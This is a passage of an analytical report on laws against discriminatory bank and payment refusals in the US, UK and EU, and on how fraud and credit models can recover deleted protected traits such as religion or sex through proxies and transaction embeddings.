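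Operation Choke Point showed why a list might have to bind supervisors as well. In Executive Order 14331, signed in August 2025, President Trump accused regulators of encouraging banks to drop lawful customers for reasons "other than individualized, objective, risk-based standards". The order directs federal agencies, and a customer cannot sue a bank for breaking it. One result was a joint rule by the Comptroller and the FDIC, in force since 9 June 2026. According to the FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), the two agencies may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk or encourage it to drop customers because of their political, social, cultural or religious views.

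The rule again uses the word "solely" for lawful but unpopular trades, which leaves room for a supervisor to act if he can name a second concern. The definition of reputation risk is harder to evade. As quoted in Compliance Alliance's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), it covers any risk to public perception "regardless of how that risk is labeled" unless the risk is clearly and directly related to the bank's financial or operational condition. An examiner who writes "stakeholder concern" instead of "reputation risk" would still break the rule.

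But the rule "only constrains agency action", so a bank supervised by either agency can still turn away a coal mine because of bad publicity. The Federal Reserve, which supervises other banks, proposed its own version in February 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

Before issuing this rule, the agencies checked whether the ground they were about to forbid was useful, which few drafters do. The Comptroller's ratings of banks' reputation risk did not predict which banks would fail once the analysis accounted for the ordinary ratings, such as those for capital and earnings. Supervisors therefore lost little by giving up the reputation ratings. The result may not carry over to fraud models, where a proxy for religion or nationality can improve predictions and banning it may let some fraud through.

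### Banning an effect

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a trait, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group. US credit lawyers call this the "effects test" because courts judge it by results.

Until July 2026, Regulation B applied both ideas to credit. Its commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude women and minority applicants more often but would probably be lawful if income predicted repayment. In an effects case, the applicant first shows that the rule refuses her group more often. The lender then shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by identifying another rule that would meet that need about as well with a smaller gap between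 groups. Suppose a card issuer's model catches 800 frauds and wrongly rejects honest Muslims at twice the rate of honest non-Muslims. If dropping one input halves the gap and the model still catches 795 frauds, the issuer would have trouble defending that input.

An effects test can expose a proxy that nobody in the bank knew about, and an inspector using it does not have to prove what anyone was thinking. But she needs refusal rates for each group, and banks seldom record customers' religion or politics. The test is also poor at detecting a single act of prejudice, because one refused customer hardly alters a bank's averages. And a difference in refusal rates that the bank can justify remains lawful, however unpleasant it is for honest customers in the group refused more often.

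The CFPB removed the test in a rule published in April 2026 and effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal. The legal dispute is about the words "on the basis of", which also appear in the credit act. The bureau argues that they refer to a lender's reasons, whereas the Fair Housing Act refers to results because it forbids making a home "unavailable" because of race. Its critics point to another section of the housing act, on mortgages, which has no such wording but under which the Supreme Court allowed effects claims in 2015. The bureau replies that this section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without effects claims, and that the credit act has no such exemption.

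History supports the critics. A 1976 Senate report invited courts to look at the effects of lenders' practices, and regulators had read the act that way for almost fifty years. The bureau gives the text more weight than the report. It also fears that lenders would adjust their policies by race to avoid lawsuits, though opponents complained that it gave no example of a lender doing so. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

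The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 over the rollback of fair lending protections (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Its co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test for discrimination and stand to lose business. The National Urban League and a community development association brought a second suit in Massachusetts, announced in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many nonbank lenders, has stopped bringing disparate impact cases (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own disparate impact tests, so a large national lender can't simply stop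 measuring disparate impact.

British law is not moving in that direction. The same idea appears in the Equality Act 2010 as indirect discrimination, and it applies to services in general, including loans, bank accounts and payments. A bank whose neutral practice puts people of one religion at a particular disadvantage must show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the practice is proportionate.

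The UK Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Essop v Home Office* is especially useful for challenging models. Older and ethnic-minority civil servants were failing a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody could explain why. The court held that the civil servants did not have to explain the difference. A customer challenging a fraud score could therefore rely on a gap in refusal rates without showing which inputs produced it. EU directives take a similar approach to race and sex in services but leave religion to national law.

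### Banning an intention

Since July 2026 the commentary to Regulation B has allowed neutral criteria with unequal effects. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and a lender has "designed or applied [it] with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of that trait. The customer has to prove both the proxy and the intention. Under this wording, a proxy is lawful if nobody intended to use it as one, even if it tracks the trait almost perfectly.

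In the Citibank case, employees' written messages helped prove intention. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $24.5 million in penalties and $1.4 million to customers over its store credit cards. The bureau found that between 2015 and 2021 employees had singled out applicants whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", especially around Glendale, California, which has a large Armenian community. Staff associated those names with fraud rings. They refused some applicants and gave them false reasons. One employee who had refused an applicant messaged a colleague to ask for reasons he could use. Supervisors told staff not to discuss the practice in writing, but some had already done so. Citibank said that a few employees had gone too far while trying to stop a real fraud ring.

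A surname ending is neutral on its face, but Citibank's staff used it because it indicated Armenian origin, so the same conduct would still break the rule today. It should not matter that they wanted to prevent fraud, not to harm Armenians. In a 1978 case about pension contributions, the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not charge women more because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the employer was still treating each woman as a member of her sex. The bureau can end consent orders early, however, and under new leadership in 2025 it did so in several other cases, including one against Toyota's lending arm.

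A lender could train a model to do what those employees did. If an engineer adds surname endings to the inputs because he expects them to identify Armenians, the case is the same as Citibank's. More likely, he gives the model the whole application form and a record of past losses, and it learns to associate certain surnames and a Glendale address with fraud. The model might refuse the same people, but no one chose the proxy, so the lender has probably done nothing wrong under the bureau's wording.

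The hard case comes a year later, when a tester reports that the model rejects Armenian applicants at three times the usual rate, and the lender keeps the model because it is profitable. The lender now knows about the disparity, but in a 1979 case about state jobs for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy would disadvantage women was not the same as intending it. Intent required that the state act "because of" the effect, not merely "in spite of" it. That was a constitutional case, but a court could easily apply the same reasoning to a lender. If the lender rejected, without giving a reason, a second model that caught as much fraud with half the gap in rejection rates, a court might infer intent from that choice.

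A model can also reproduce deliberate discrimination by people other than its engineer. If Citibank had trained a model to detect fraud using its employees' refusals from 2015 to 2021 as examples, the model would have learned to reject Armenians because the employees did. The engineer could truthfully say that he had never thought about Armenians. An inspector who read only his emails would clear the lender, so she should also ask who labelled the training data and on what grounds.

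Industry commenters asked the bureau to state that statistical gaps alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. An individual asked it to confirm that it could still act against the deliberate use of proxies, and the bureau said its new commentary settled that point. It also declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' ethnicity to check their own compliance. Combined with an intention test, that refusal gives a cautious lender a reason not to check for gaps, because a report showing one could become evidence against it.

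A drafter who prefers an intention test can remove some of that incentive. The rule could treat a lender as intending an effect if the lender learns that an input is a proxy and keeps using it even though an equally good substitute exists. It could also protect a lender that tests its model and promptly fixes any problems it finds. It could require a dated note explaining why the lender added each input, so that inspectors have evidence other than emails.

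### Permitting only named grounds

The fifth approach lists the permitted grounds instead of the forbidden ones. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic payment account and lets a bank close one only if the customer deliberately used it for illegal purposes, made no transactions for two years, gave false information to get it, is no longer legally resident in the EU, or has opened another suitable account in the same country. Member states may add a few further grounds. The UK keeps a similar list for basic accounts at its largest banks. An inspector only has to match each closure to a permitted ground and check the facts. Politics and reputation are not on the list, so no one has to prove that they were the real reason. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't restrict whom a bank investigates. If a bank looks for illegal use mainly among customers with foreign names, it will find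 it mainly among them, and each closure will still have a valid ground.

Florida and Tennessee define the kind of reason that is permitted instead of listing every forbidden one. Besides politics and religion, they forbid refusals based on any factor that is not "a quantitative, impartial, and risk-based standard". The phrase resembles the wording of a rule that the Comptroller issued in January 2021 and shelved two weeks later. The standard would stop most of what the Comptroller's review found at the nine large banks, because a reason such as "contrary to our values" is not quantitative. Refusals by a model meet the standard more easily than refusals by a person. A fraud score of 93 is certainly quantitative, and a model that has learned from past losses is risk-based. If the training data contained more fraud among mosque donors, a refused donor could argue only that the score was not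 "impartial", a word that neither law defines.

Both laws also require an analysis of "risk factors unique to each current or prospective customer". This requirement is aimed at de-risking, and a bank that drops every money transmitter at once would have trouble meeting it. But a scoring model always rates a customer using the outcomes of similar customers, so a strict reading would outlaw most fraud scores. No court is likely to read it that way. A strict reading would also stop a bank from closing an account merely because it loses money, since poor profitability is quantitative and impartial but not a risk in the usual sense. That restriction would help charities and money transmitters more than any ban on considering religion, but if the drafters wanted it, they should have stated it explicitly.

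### Which refusals the laws cover

Laws with similar wording can apply to very different refusals. The table compares the main ones.

| Law | Credit | Accounts | Single payments | Traits covered | Is an unequal effect enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | No | Only if on credit | Race, religion, national origin, sex and others; not politics or trade | Not under Regulation B since July 2026 |
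| Florida's statute | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Politics, religion, business sector | No clear provision |
| Tennessee's fair access law | No | Yes, at institutions with over $100 billion in assets | Unclear | Politics, religion, business sector | No clear provision |
| Comptroller and FDIC rule | Supervisors only | Supervisors only | Supervisors only | Political, social, cultural and religious views; lawful trade | No |
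| UK Equality Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Race, religion or belief, sex and others; not trade | Yes, unless justified |
| UK and EU payment-account rules | No | Consumers' accounts | Only as part of access to the account | Political opinion, religion, ethnic origin and others | Not settled |

Florida's list originally applied to institutions with a Florida charter. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses State Requirements of Fair Access to Financial Services* (2024), a 2024 amendment appears to extend it to banks chartered elsewhere. Tennessee's law excludes loans, so it would not have helped the firearms businesses that Wells Fargo declined to lend to.

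Single payments have the least protection. Florida and Tennessee ban refusals of "services", but a court could decide that one declined transfer is not a service. Suppose an American's bank declines her debit-card donation to a political campaign because of a fraud score. The credit act does not apply because she is spending her own money, and it does not cover politics. In most states, no other law clearly protects her. An older federal statute gives people of all races the same right to make contracts, including those for bank accounts, but it does not cover religion or politics and requires proof of intentional discrimination. In 2022 the CFPB tried to extend protection for accounts by telling its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas threw out the policy the following year.

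Merchants can also fall outside these protections. Tennessee's definition of a financial institution includes banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders, but not the independent processors that vet many shops for card payments. In Britain, a vape shop that loses its account because of its trade has no claim under the Equality Act, and the payment-account rules protect only consumers. The payment-account rules already prohibited discrimination over political opinion when Coutts' committee met to discuss Farage.

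### The case for lists, and the conflict with crime control

Critics of lists tend to undervalue their practical advantages. The WePay employee who set up a search for "MAGA" could have read Florida's list and understood that he must not act on the results. A supervisor can check a model's inputs in a day, while a study of who gets refused takes months and needs data that the bank may not have. Florida also requires each institution to attest every year, under penalty of perjury, whether it is complying. This gives the officer who signs a personal reason to ask the fraud team what goes into the score. She can be much surer about the inputs, however, than about what the model infers from them.

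A list is also a public statement of what a society considers wrong. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that campaigned for Tennessee's law, presented the law as protection for people "of every political and religious stripe". That fairly describes the clauses on politics and religion. The items about fossil fuels and diversity training are more selective, and a later legislature with different sympathies could replace them.

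Banks worry most that these bans will conflict with their duties to fight crime. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official warned members of Congress that state laws like Florida's could interfere with banks' national-security obligations and help criminals use the financial system. The conflict is partly real. International standards require banks to make extra checks on foreign politicians and their associates because of the risk of bribery, and a politician could call this discrimination based on political affiliation. A bank that notices payments to an extremist group is also looking at affiliations. Federal sanctions law would override a state ban where the two clearly conflicted, but many refusals are based on suspicion rather than a legal prohibition.

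Tennessee makes an exception for customers who are "engaged in fraud, criminal conduct" or certain other activities. Taken literally, this requires the bank to be right, but a bank that refuses a payment with a 3% chance of fraud is usually wrong. It would have to defend the refusal as risk-based instead. Florida handles complaints involving suspicious activity separately. If the bank's response indicates that it acted on suspicion, the state regulator first examines the case under the state's money-laundering law, and considers whether politics or religion was the cause only if it finds no basis there. The regulator may therefore never examine the political motive of a bank that also had some basis for suspicion. Federal secrecy rules can also limit what the bank may tell the state about a suspicious activity report.

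The Comptroller and the FDIC instead left illicit finance within ordinary supervision, provided that it is not used as a pretext for policing reputation. A drafter could make that condition easier to enforce by requiring the bank to record, before it refuses, the particular payment or fact that aroused suspicion. An inspector can check "unexplained cash deposits of £9,000 in March" against the account and against how the bank treated other customers with similar deposits, but cannot do the same with an entry that says only "financial crime risk".

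## How a model recovers a trait that has been deleted

A bank can obey a ban on using religion by deleting every field that records it, along with the names of mosques and churches among its payees. Its fraud model may still give Muslim customers higher fraud scores. Training fits the model to past losses as closely as the remaining data allow, so if the deleted trait helped to predict those losses, correlated data can partly replace it. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (Hajian, 2013) already described discrimination through neutral data that correlate strongly with a forbidden trait.

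Some payment companies have no demographic fields to delete. Mastercard, for example, does not collect demographic data on cardholders. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) used synthetic Mastercard data, so it relied on a third party for data on sex, ethnicity and age.

### Where the deleted weight goes

Statisticians call the effect omitted-variable bias. Leaving out constants, suppose that a customer's risk is

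risk = β*x* + γ*z*,

where *x* is an input that the bank may use and *z* is the forbidden trait, equal to 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. β and γ are the weights a model would learn if it had both. If members differ from other customers in *x*, then *x* gives a rough guess at *z*. Write that guess as a straight line, *z* = δ*x* + *e*, where δ is the slope of *z* on *x* and *e* is the part of *z* that *x* cannot predict. Substituting this for *z* gives

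risk = β*x* + γ(δ*x* + *e*) = (β + γδ)*x* + γ*e*.

A model without *z* cannot use *e*, so its weight on *x* becomes β + γδ. The β term reflects *x*'s own connection with risk, and γδ reflects the deleted trait's connection with risk, as captured by *x*. The extra weight disappears only if the trait has no separate connection with the recorded risk (γ = 0) or *x* does not vary with the trait (δ = 0).

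Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 belong to a religious minority. Habit A, shopping at a certain chain of grocers, is common among members (60%) and rare among others (5%). Of the 1,050 customers with the habit, 600 are members, or 57%. Of the 8,950 without it, 400 are members, or about 4%. The slope δ is the difference between these two shares, about 0.53. Suppose also that members score 10 points higher in the bank's past data (γ = 10) and that the choice of grocer does not affect risk (β = 0). A model that has the trait gives the grocer no weight. Once the bank deletes the trait, shopping there adds 5.3 points to a customer's score.

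The 450 non-members who shop at the grocer now get the same penalty as the 600 members who shop there, while the 400 members who shop elsewhere mostly escape it. The average gap between members and non-members shrinks from 10 points to 2.9. Deleting the trait has helped members as a group, though probably less than the drafter expected, and has raised the scores of some non-members.

### How two weak clues make a strong one

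A flexible model with many inputs in effect replaces *z* with the best guess that can be made from all of them together. Suppose the inputs also include habit B, a monthly transfer to a particular country, which 70% of members and 4% of others make. If the two habits are independent within each group, the customers divide as follows.

| Habits | Members | Others | Share who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
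| Both A and B | 420 | 18 | 96% |
| A without B | 180 | 432 | 29% |
| B without A | 280 | 342 | 45% |
| Neither | 120 | 8,208 | 1% |

The odds that a customer is a member start at 1 to 9. Habit A is 12 times as common among members as among others, so knowing about it alone raises the chance of membership to 57%. Habit B is 17.5 times as common among members, so knowing about it alone raises the chance to 66%. Together, the two habits multiply the odds by 210, to 210 to 9, which is a 96% chance.

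Habits A and B form a *joint proxy*, a set of inputs that reveal a trait together though none does so strongly alone. A rule banning any input that gives more than a 70% chance of membership would allow both. A model that scores each combination separately would restore 5.4 points of the original 10-point gap between members and others, compared with 2.9 from habit A alone.

Real joint proxies can be ordinary purchases. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) gives the example of baby formula, nappies and a crib, which together point to a recent birth far more strongly than any one of them does. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure proxies by how well all the inputs jointly predict the trait. They consider removing the trait alone ineffective because the other inputs encode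 it redundantly.

However, the 96% depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the two habits are independent. If half of the non-members who shop at the grocer also sent money to that country, 225 of them would have both habits instead of 18, and the chance of membership would be 65%, no better than from habit B alone. Habits are often linked in practice because they tend to share causes, such as living in the same neighbourhood.

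The size of the group also matters. If members were one in a thousand customers instead of one in ten, the same two habits would give only a 17% chance of membership. Sharma (2026) makes the same point in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, using a 95% standard of proof. To meet it, the evidence must multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, and by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Small religious minorities are therefore harder to identify with confidence, although a model can raise their scores a little without that confidence.

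An input can also have a value that reveals a trait even if the input correlates weakly with that trait overall. Sharma describes an input that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for only some of its members. A payment to a synagogue's building fund is close to this. So few customers make one that the input hardly correlates with being Jewish, but a non-linear model can treat those few customers quite differently from the rest.

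### Models that build their own inputs

In the example above, somebody at the bank had defined the habits. Analysts have traditionally written such features by hand ("number of transfers abroad in 90 days"), and an inspector could read the feature names in a list. Payment companies are now training *foundation models*, large models that learn from raw histories and can adapt to many tasks, so much of the work of writing features by hand is no longer necessary.

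*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built by Nubank, a digital bank founded in Brazil. It turns each transaction into a short string of codes for the direction of the payment, its amount (in one of 21 bands), the month, day and weekday, and fragments of the text description. The model is trained to predict the next code in a customer's history, much as a chatbot's model is trained to predict the next word. The customer's religion is not an input, but the next payment is easier to predict with some record of what sort of customer is paying, and training produces one. This record is an *embedding*, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Nubank's larger version) that summarises the history. A further stage combines the embedding with other data, such as credit-bureau scores, to estimate the risk of default.

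Religion could be spread over several hundred numbers in the list, mixed with income, age and a taste for takeaway food, so no single number has to represent it. Nubank also found that it could drop 90% of the hand-made transaction features that the model had made redundant, with no loss of performance. The system is now used for credit decisions on more than 100 million people in one of the bank's markets. An inspector who checked what it takes from their transactions would find amounts, dates and descriptions, none of which is on any forbidden-feature list.

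*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries, including app activity and messages as well as payments. The largest version caught 65% more external fraud than Revolut's existing model, and a larger share of its alerts were correct. Its inputs include the hour and the day of the week. A customer who never spends anything between Friday evening and Saturday evening may be an observant Jew, and one whose restaurant payments move to after sunset for a month may be Muslim. The tests covered business tasks such as credit scoring and product recommendation, so they do not show whether the model has learned either pattern, but it has the data to learn both without anyone specifying them.

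Visa's researchers trained a model on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) report in *TREASURE* that, by an internal measure, it detected abnormal behaviour 111% better than the system then in use, and that Visa was working towards full deployment. The model takes five attributes that stay fixed for a card and sixteen that change with each payment, but Visa keeps their names secret. In a plot of the embeddings of 500 merchants from ten countries and regions, merchants from the same place clustered together. A separate plot of 500 merchants from ten types of business placed chemists near grocers. The model was trained to predict both the country and the category of the next merchant, so neither result is very surprising.

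Visa has a second model of this kind, *TransactionGPT* (2025), trained on billions of transactions. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting the cash flow of businesses, also lists one from the fraud-detection company Featurespace. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, announced in May 2025 that its foundation model had raised the detection of card-testing attacks on large merchants from 59% to 97%. In such an attack, criminals try out stolen card numbers with small purchases. Of these models, Stripe's is the one most plainly meant to stop payments, but outsiders know the least about it because Stripe has published much less about how it works than Nubank or Revolut has about theirs.

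### What payment data reveal about people

Early attempts to infer personality from spending had limited success. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) matched two million bank spending records with questionnaires from 2,193 account holders. Its random-forest model, which averages many decision trees, predicted the five standard personality traits with an average correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* (Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues) added measures of how 1,306 bank customers' spending varied over time, and still found the task difficult.

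Sex is much easier to recover. Researchers usually report a score called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A common test uses card histories from about 15,000 clients of the Russian bank Sberbank, which *LATTE* (2025) describes as anonymised sequences of items such as amount, merchant category and transaction type. *LLM4ES* (2025) adapted a language model to these histories and scored 0.875 for sex. An older, simpler method that uses no language model scored 0.882, and combining the two improved on the older method's score by only about 1%.

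The best public evidence on race comes from shopping data. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) studied 4,248 American customers and 1.8 million purchases. They recorded only whether each person had ever bought something from each of 1,619 product categories, and trained a standard classifier on the result. It scored about 0.9 for sex, 0.81 for being Black and 0.76 for being Asian. The predictions of race relied on many weak clues rather than any single category. Customers who bought pickles, for example, were somewhat more likely to be white and less likely to be Black. The scores for race were still rising when the researchers ran out of categories, so a company with more data would probably do better. A bank has less detail, because it usually sees the merchant and the amount ("Amazon, £23.07") but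 not the items bought.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested a language model on the same Amazon purchase histories. The model guessed traits without any training on customers whose traits were known, and it did worse than the trained classifier on four questions about health and habits.

| Trait reported for the household | Trained classifier (Berke and colleagues) | Language model reading the raw history (Mitsuhashi and colleagues) |
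|---|---|---|
| Smokes cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Uses marijuana | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Drinks alcohol | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Has diabetes | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The two studies selected their customers differently, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap for cigarettes is too large to dismiss. Anyone who asked a chatbot whether these purchases reveal smoking would have concluded that they don't, yet a simple classifier trained on data that included known smokers did much better than chance. Noisy survey answers can also hide a trait. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, and when Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and did not share an account, the score for diabetes rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

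The language model did better on events that change what people buy. It scored 0.82 for a pregnancy and 0.79 for a new child. It failed on job loss and divorce, scoring only about 0.5 for each, though a lender would want to know about both.

A major Japanese bank already uses the same technique for marketing. It uses a language model to infer the likely type of customer behind each of about 50,000 common pairs of counterparty name and payment direction. Someone who pays a music school is probably a pupil or a parent, while someone the school pays is probably a teacher. The bank then applies these inferences to tens of millions of customers. This costs roughly 1/300 as much as having the model read each customer's history, so cost no longer prevents this kind of profiling. Mitsuhashi and colleagues deliberately excluded sexual orientation from the inferred traits. They do not give accuracy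 figures for the bank's own customers, and nothing suggests that the bank uses the profiles to refuse anyone.

Names are the most revealing part of a bank transfer. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, asked language models to predict the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. The best result was 84.7% correct, compared with 68.2% for the standard American method, which combines surnames with the make-up of the neighbourhood. The samples were balanced across groups, so accuracy among a bank's real customers could differ. The models also identified the religious sect of 64.3% of Lebanese voters and the caste category of 74.0% of people in Indian land records. They needed no additional training data, so the method can be used in countries where nobody has compiled a table of surnames.

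The short note that many people attach to a transfer can reveal still more. *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data* (2023) predicted users' sex accurately, and their politics less accurately, from public transactions on Venmo, an American payment app. It also cites earlier work in which notes revealed that users attended Alcoholics Anonymous.

Since then, language models have become good at guessing politics from longer texts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Reddit and Debate.org, and both identified political alignment reliably even when the discussion was not openly political. Combining the guesses from many posts by the same person improved accuracy substantially, and a bank has years of notes from the same customer to combine. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*,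 found that much simpler classifiers could often beat a naive guess at sex, country or personality type from Reddit comments, though the results varied with the topic. A payment note such as "thanks for Friday" contains far less information than a Reddit comment, so these results show that models can infer traits from text, but not how often they could do so from payment notes.

Some confident inferences are also poorly supported. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI system reasonably inferred a connection to the Jewish community from contacts that included a Jewish federation. But it also told a user that they were a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. A bank that relied on such guesses could refuse people over a religion they do not have, and a ban that protected only actual members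 would not help them.

### From a trait in the data to a refusal

These studies show that traits *can be inferred* from payments and similar data. Showing that a particular model *encodes* a trait, meaning that its internal numbers carry the information, takes separate evidence, and so does showing that the model's refusals *depend* on it. A customer could show that her religion is easy to guess from her payments without showing that the bank's model infers it, let alone that the model declined her card because of it.

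To find out whether a model encodes a trait, researchers freeze the model and train a simple classifier to predict the trait from its embeddings. Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025), in *Open Banking Foundational Model*, did this with a model that the payment company Trustly had trained on 10 million bank accounts in the United States and Canada. The embeddings carried information about the holder's sex, age group and even first name, though Trustly had removed personal identifiers from the data. The classifier for sex also improved as the model was trained to predict missing parts of transactions, though nothing in that task referred to sex. The company published only relative scores, in which 1 is the best of four methods and 0 the worst, so outsiders can't tell whether the best method was nearly always right or only slightly better than chance.

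Encoding a trait does not harm the customer if the later stage that produces the risk score does not use it. Butvinik, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Contrastive Transformer for Financial Crime Detection*, give an example from NICE Actimize, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Their embeddings alone predicted fraud fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86. Adding them to a model that already had 30 hand-made features left its AUC practically unchanged, at 0.92. The embeddings encoded something about fraud, but the existing features already covered most of it.

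Two models with the same overall accuracy can still refuse different people. The combined model caught slightly more fraud at some thresholds and slightly less at others, so it must have ranked some payments differently. To show that a model's decisions depend on a trait, an investigator has to change the information about that trait while holding other relevant facts constant, and see whether the decisions change. The papers from Visa, Revolut and Nubank focus on predictive performance and do not compare refusals of honest customers by religion or ethnicity.

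γ, the trait's own weight in the formula, largely determines whether refusals come to depend on that trait. It comes from the outcomes that the bank records, so it can be positive even if members of a group do not commit more fraud. Visa's TREASURE model learns to predict network signals, including whether a payment was approved or declined. Yeh and colleagues connect this sort of prediction with Visa's stand-in service, which approves or declines payments for an issuer whose systems are unavailable. Such a model could copy issuers' unfair refusals, as one trained on Citibank's refusals would have done. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced biases into seven public datasets and found that proxies combined with biased outcomes could do far more harm than the problem that usually gets attention, having too few members of the group in the data.

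If γ really is zero, the trait adds nothing to the score, however easy it is to infer. Suppose Conservative and Labour voters commit fraud equally often after accounting for the model's other inputs. A fraud model trained on enough accurately recorded cases should not learn to treat them differently, even if their donations make their politics obvious. A model trained on only a few dozen frauds may still do so by chance.

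Inference also fails when the data is only weakly related to the trait. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) predicted age from people's movements with an AUC of about 0.85, but sex with only about 0.6, although sex is one of the easiest traits to infer from card payments. Sparse purchase histories should also protect people, but less than one might expect. When Berke and colleagues kept a random 1% of product categories, their score for sex was still above 0.6, and with 15% it was above 0.8. Trustly's model typically used fewer than 20 transactions per account.

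Whether a model recovers a deleted trait can also differ between tasks within one bank. Revolut's embeddings improved its fraud and credit models but did 47% worse than its existing system at detecting money laundering. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's design, which processes each customer's history separately, while the existing system also uses links between customers. Those links could reveal a trait such as religion, since people often send money to relatives and to members of the same congregation. A bank that finds its fraud model does not depend on religion would therefore still have to test its money-laundering model.

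## What happened when decision-makers were denied a trait

A model that reconstructs a deleted trait from its other inputs might keep refusing mostly the same people. In the cases researchers have measured, deleting the trait sometimes helped the group lawmakers wanted to protect and sometimes harmed it. At one US lender, it helped one protected group and harmed another.

These cases come from loans, job applications and insurance, the closest available to evidence on payment refusals. No published experiment seems to compare which honest customers a payment-fraud or money-laundering model refuses when run with and without a protected trait.

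### Women applying for loans

*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated consumer lending under three kinds of law. Outside mortgages, US law generally stops lenders from collecting or using an applicant's sex. EU countries let lenders collect it but not use it in decisions about individuals, and Singapore allows both. The simulation used public records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender.

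Women in these data were better borrowers than men, other things being equal. *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that withholding applicants' sex from the models increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profits by about 0.25%. The article explains the harm with an invented example. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five. Women tend to have less work experience, and about 80% of past borrowers are men. A model that isn't given applicants' sex learns mostly from men how risky a borrower with three years of experience is, so it refuses the woman.

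The 2.8 is hard to interpret because it compares how often approvals turned out to be correct for each sex. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard, or it may just have many very safe female customers. Suppose it approves everyone with less than a 10% risk of default, and most approved women are at 2% while most approved men are at 8%. The women will repay more often even though the standard is the same. Refusal rates are more informative. In one simulation described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting lenders consider sex cut women's refusal rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

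Kelley and colleagues attribute the harm to omitted-variable bias only in the older statistical models. In machine learning, they found that deleting sex changed how the model was built. Some inputs help predict default only in combination with sex, so the procedure that selects inputs may drop them once sex is gone. A bank that deletes a trait and retrains may therefore get a substantially different model.

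The researchers also tried guessing the missing trait. A lender that operates in several countries could train a model to predict sex where it is allowed to collect that information, then use the predictions where it isn't. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70%. An American lender that did this would probably break Regulation B's ban on intentional proxies.

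*The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva and Matuszyk, 2019) examines about 79,000 car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. About 1.3% of the women and 1.8% of the men had missed two monthly payments in a row. A scoring model without sex was as accurate as one with it (both had an AUC of 0.89 on loans set aside for testing), so the bank would have had little commercial reason to prefer either model, though the choice mattered more to applicants. The table shows which unmarried applicants each model would refuse if the lender turned down 60% of them, one of nine refusal rates that the researchers tried. They left out married applicants because husbands often apply on a couple's behalf.

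| Model | Men refused | Women refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 71% | 45% | 26 points |
| Without sex | 65% | 54% | 11 points |

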